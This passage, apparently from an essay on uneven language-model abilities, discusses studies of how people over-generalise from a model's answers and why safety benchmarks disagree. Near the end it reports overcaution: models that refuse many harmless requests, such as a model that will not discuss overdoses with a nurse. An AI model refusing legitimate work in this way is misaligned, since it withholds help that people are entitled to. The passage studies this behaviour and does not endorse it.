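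For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Someone who learns that a model can answer questions about a television sitcom does not conclude that it can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change them. BERT predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

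In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect people's confidence about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to affect it. Marcus makes a similar inference from chess to laws that protect people, and this inference is less reliable for models than for people.

A model's successes can also mislead people. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of calculus. That user will then get more wrong answers than one who trusts the first model only with arithmetic, even though the second model is more capable.

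Vafa and colleagues checked whether real models cause this problem by comparing eight models' answers with the confidence that BERT predicted people would have in them. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers mattered equally. When a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca 7B scored highest, at 0.392. They conclude that larger models can do worse when mistakes matter more, because people trust them too much. The gap is tiny, though, and it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on predicted beliefs, so it is weaker evidence than the survey. Morris and colleagues suggest a related comparison, between how jagged a model is on benchmarks and how jagged it seems to its users.

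### Good scores are weak evidence too

People who defend language models sometimes dismiss letter-counting errors by arguing that a model's skill at one task does not predict its skill at related tasks. If they are right, a good score on one ethics test is also weak evidence of how the model will handle other norms.

In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 70B correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy, and people who saw this became more confident that it would get a simple moral question right. The question described one narrator who had stuck a knife in someone's heart and another who had taken away his son's games for skipping school, and asked which of them had done something clearly wrong. The model answered incorrectly.

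Desai and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Benchmarks that supposedly measure the same aspect of safety, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently, and some were negatively correlated. Benchmarks with the same scoring format agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject, so a good score may partly reflect a model's skill at multiple-choice questions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that many of the safety benchmarks that do not simply track capability correlate very little with one another. The exceptions are three tests of jailbreak resistance.

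Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a high refusal score can be a sign that a model refuses too much. A hospital that chose a model for its high refusal rate might find that it would not discuss overdoses with a nurse.

Ethics tests are still more informative about norms than spelling tests, because they sample the judgments in question, and a broad set of them samples more of those judgments. But for a rule that a model must never break, a failure is more informative than a success. One breach proves that the model can break the rule, while a model that breaks it 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of passing 100 independent tests. It would take about 300 such tests without a breach to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and that confidence would apply only to situations like those in the tests.
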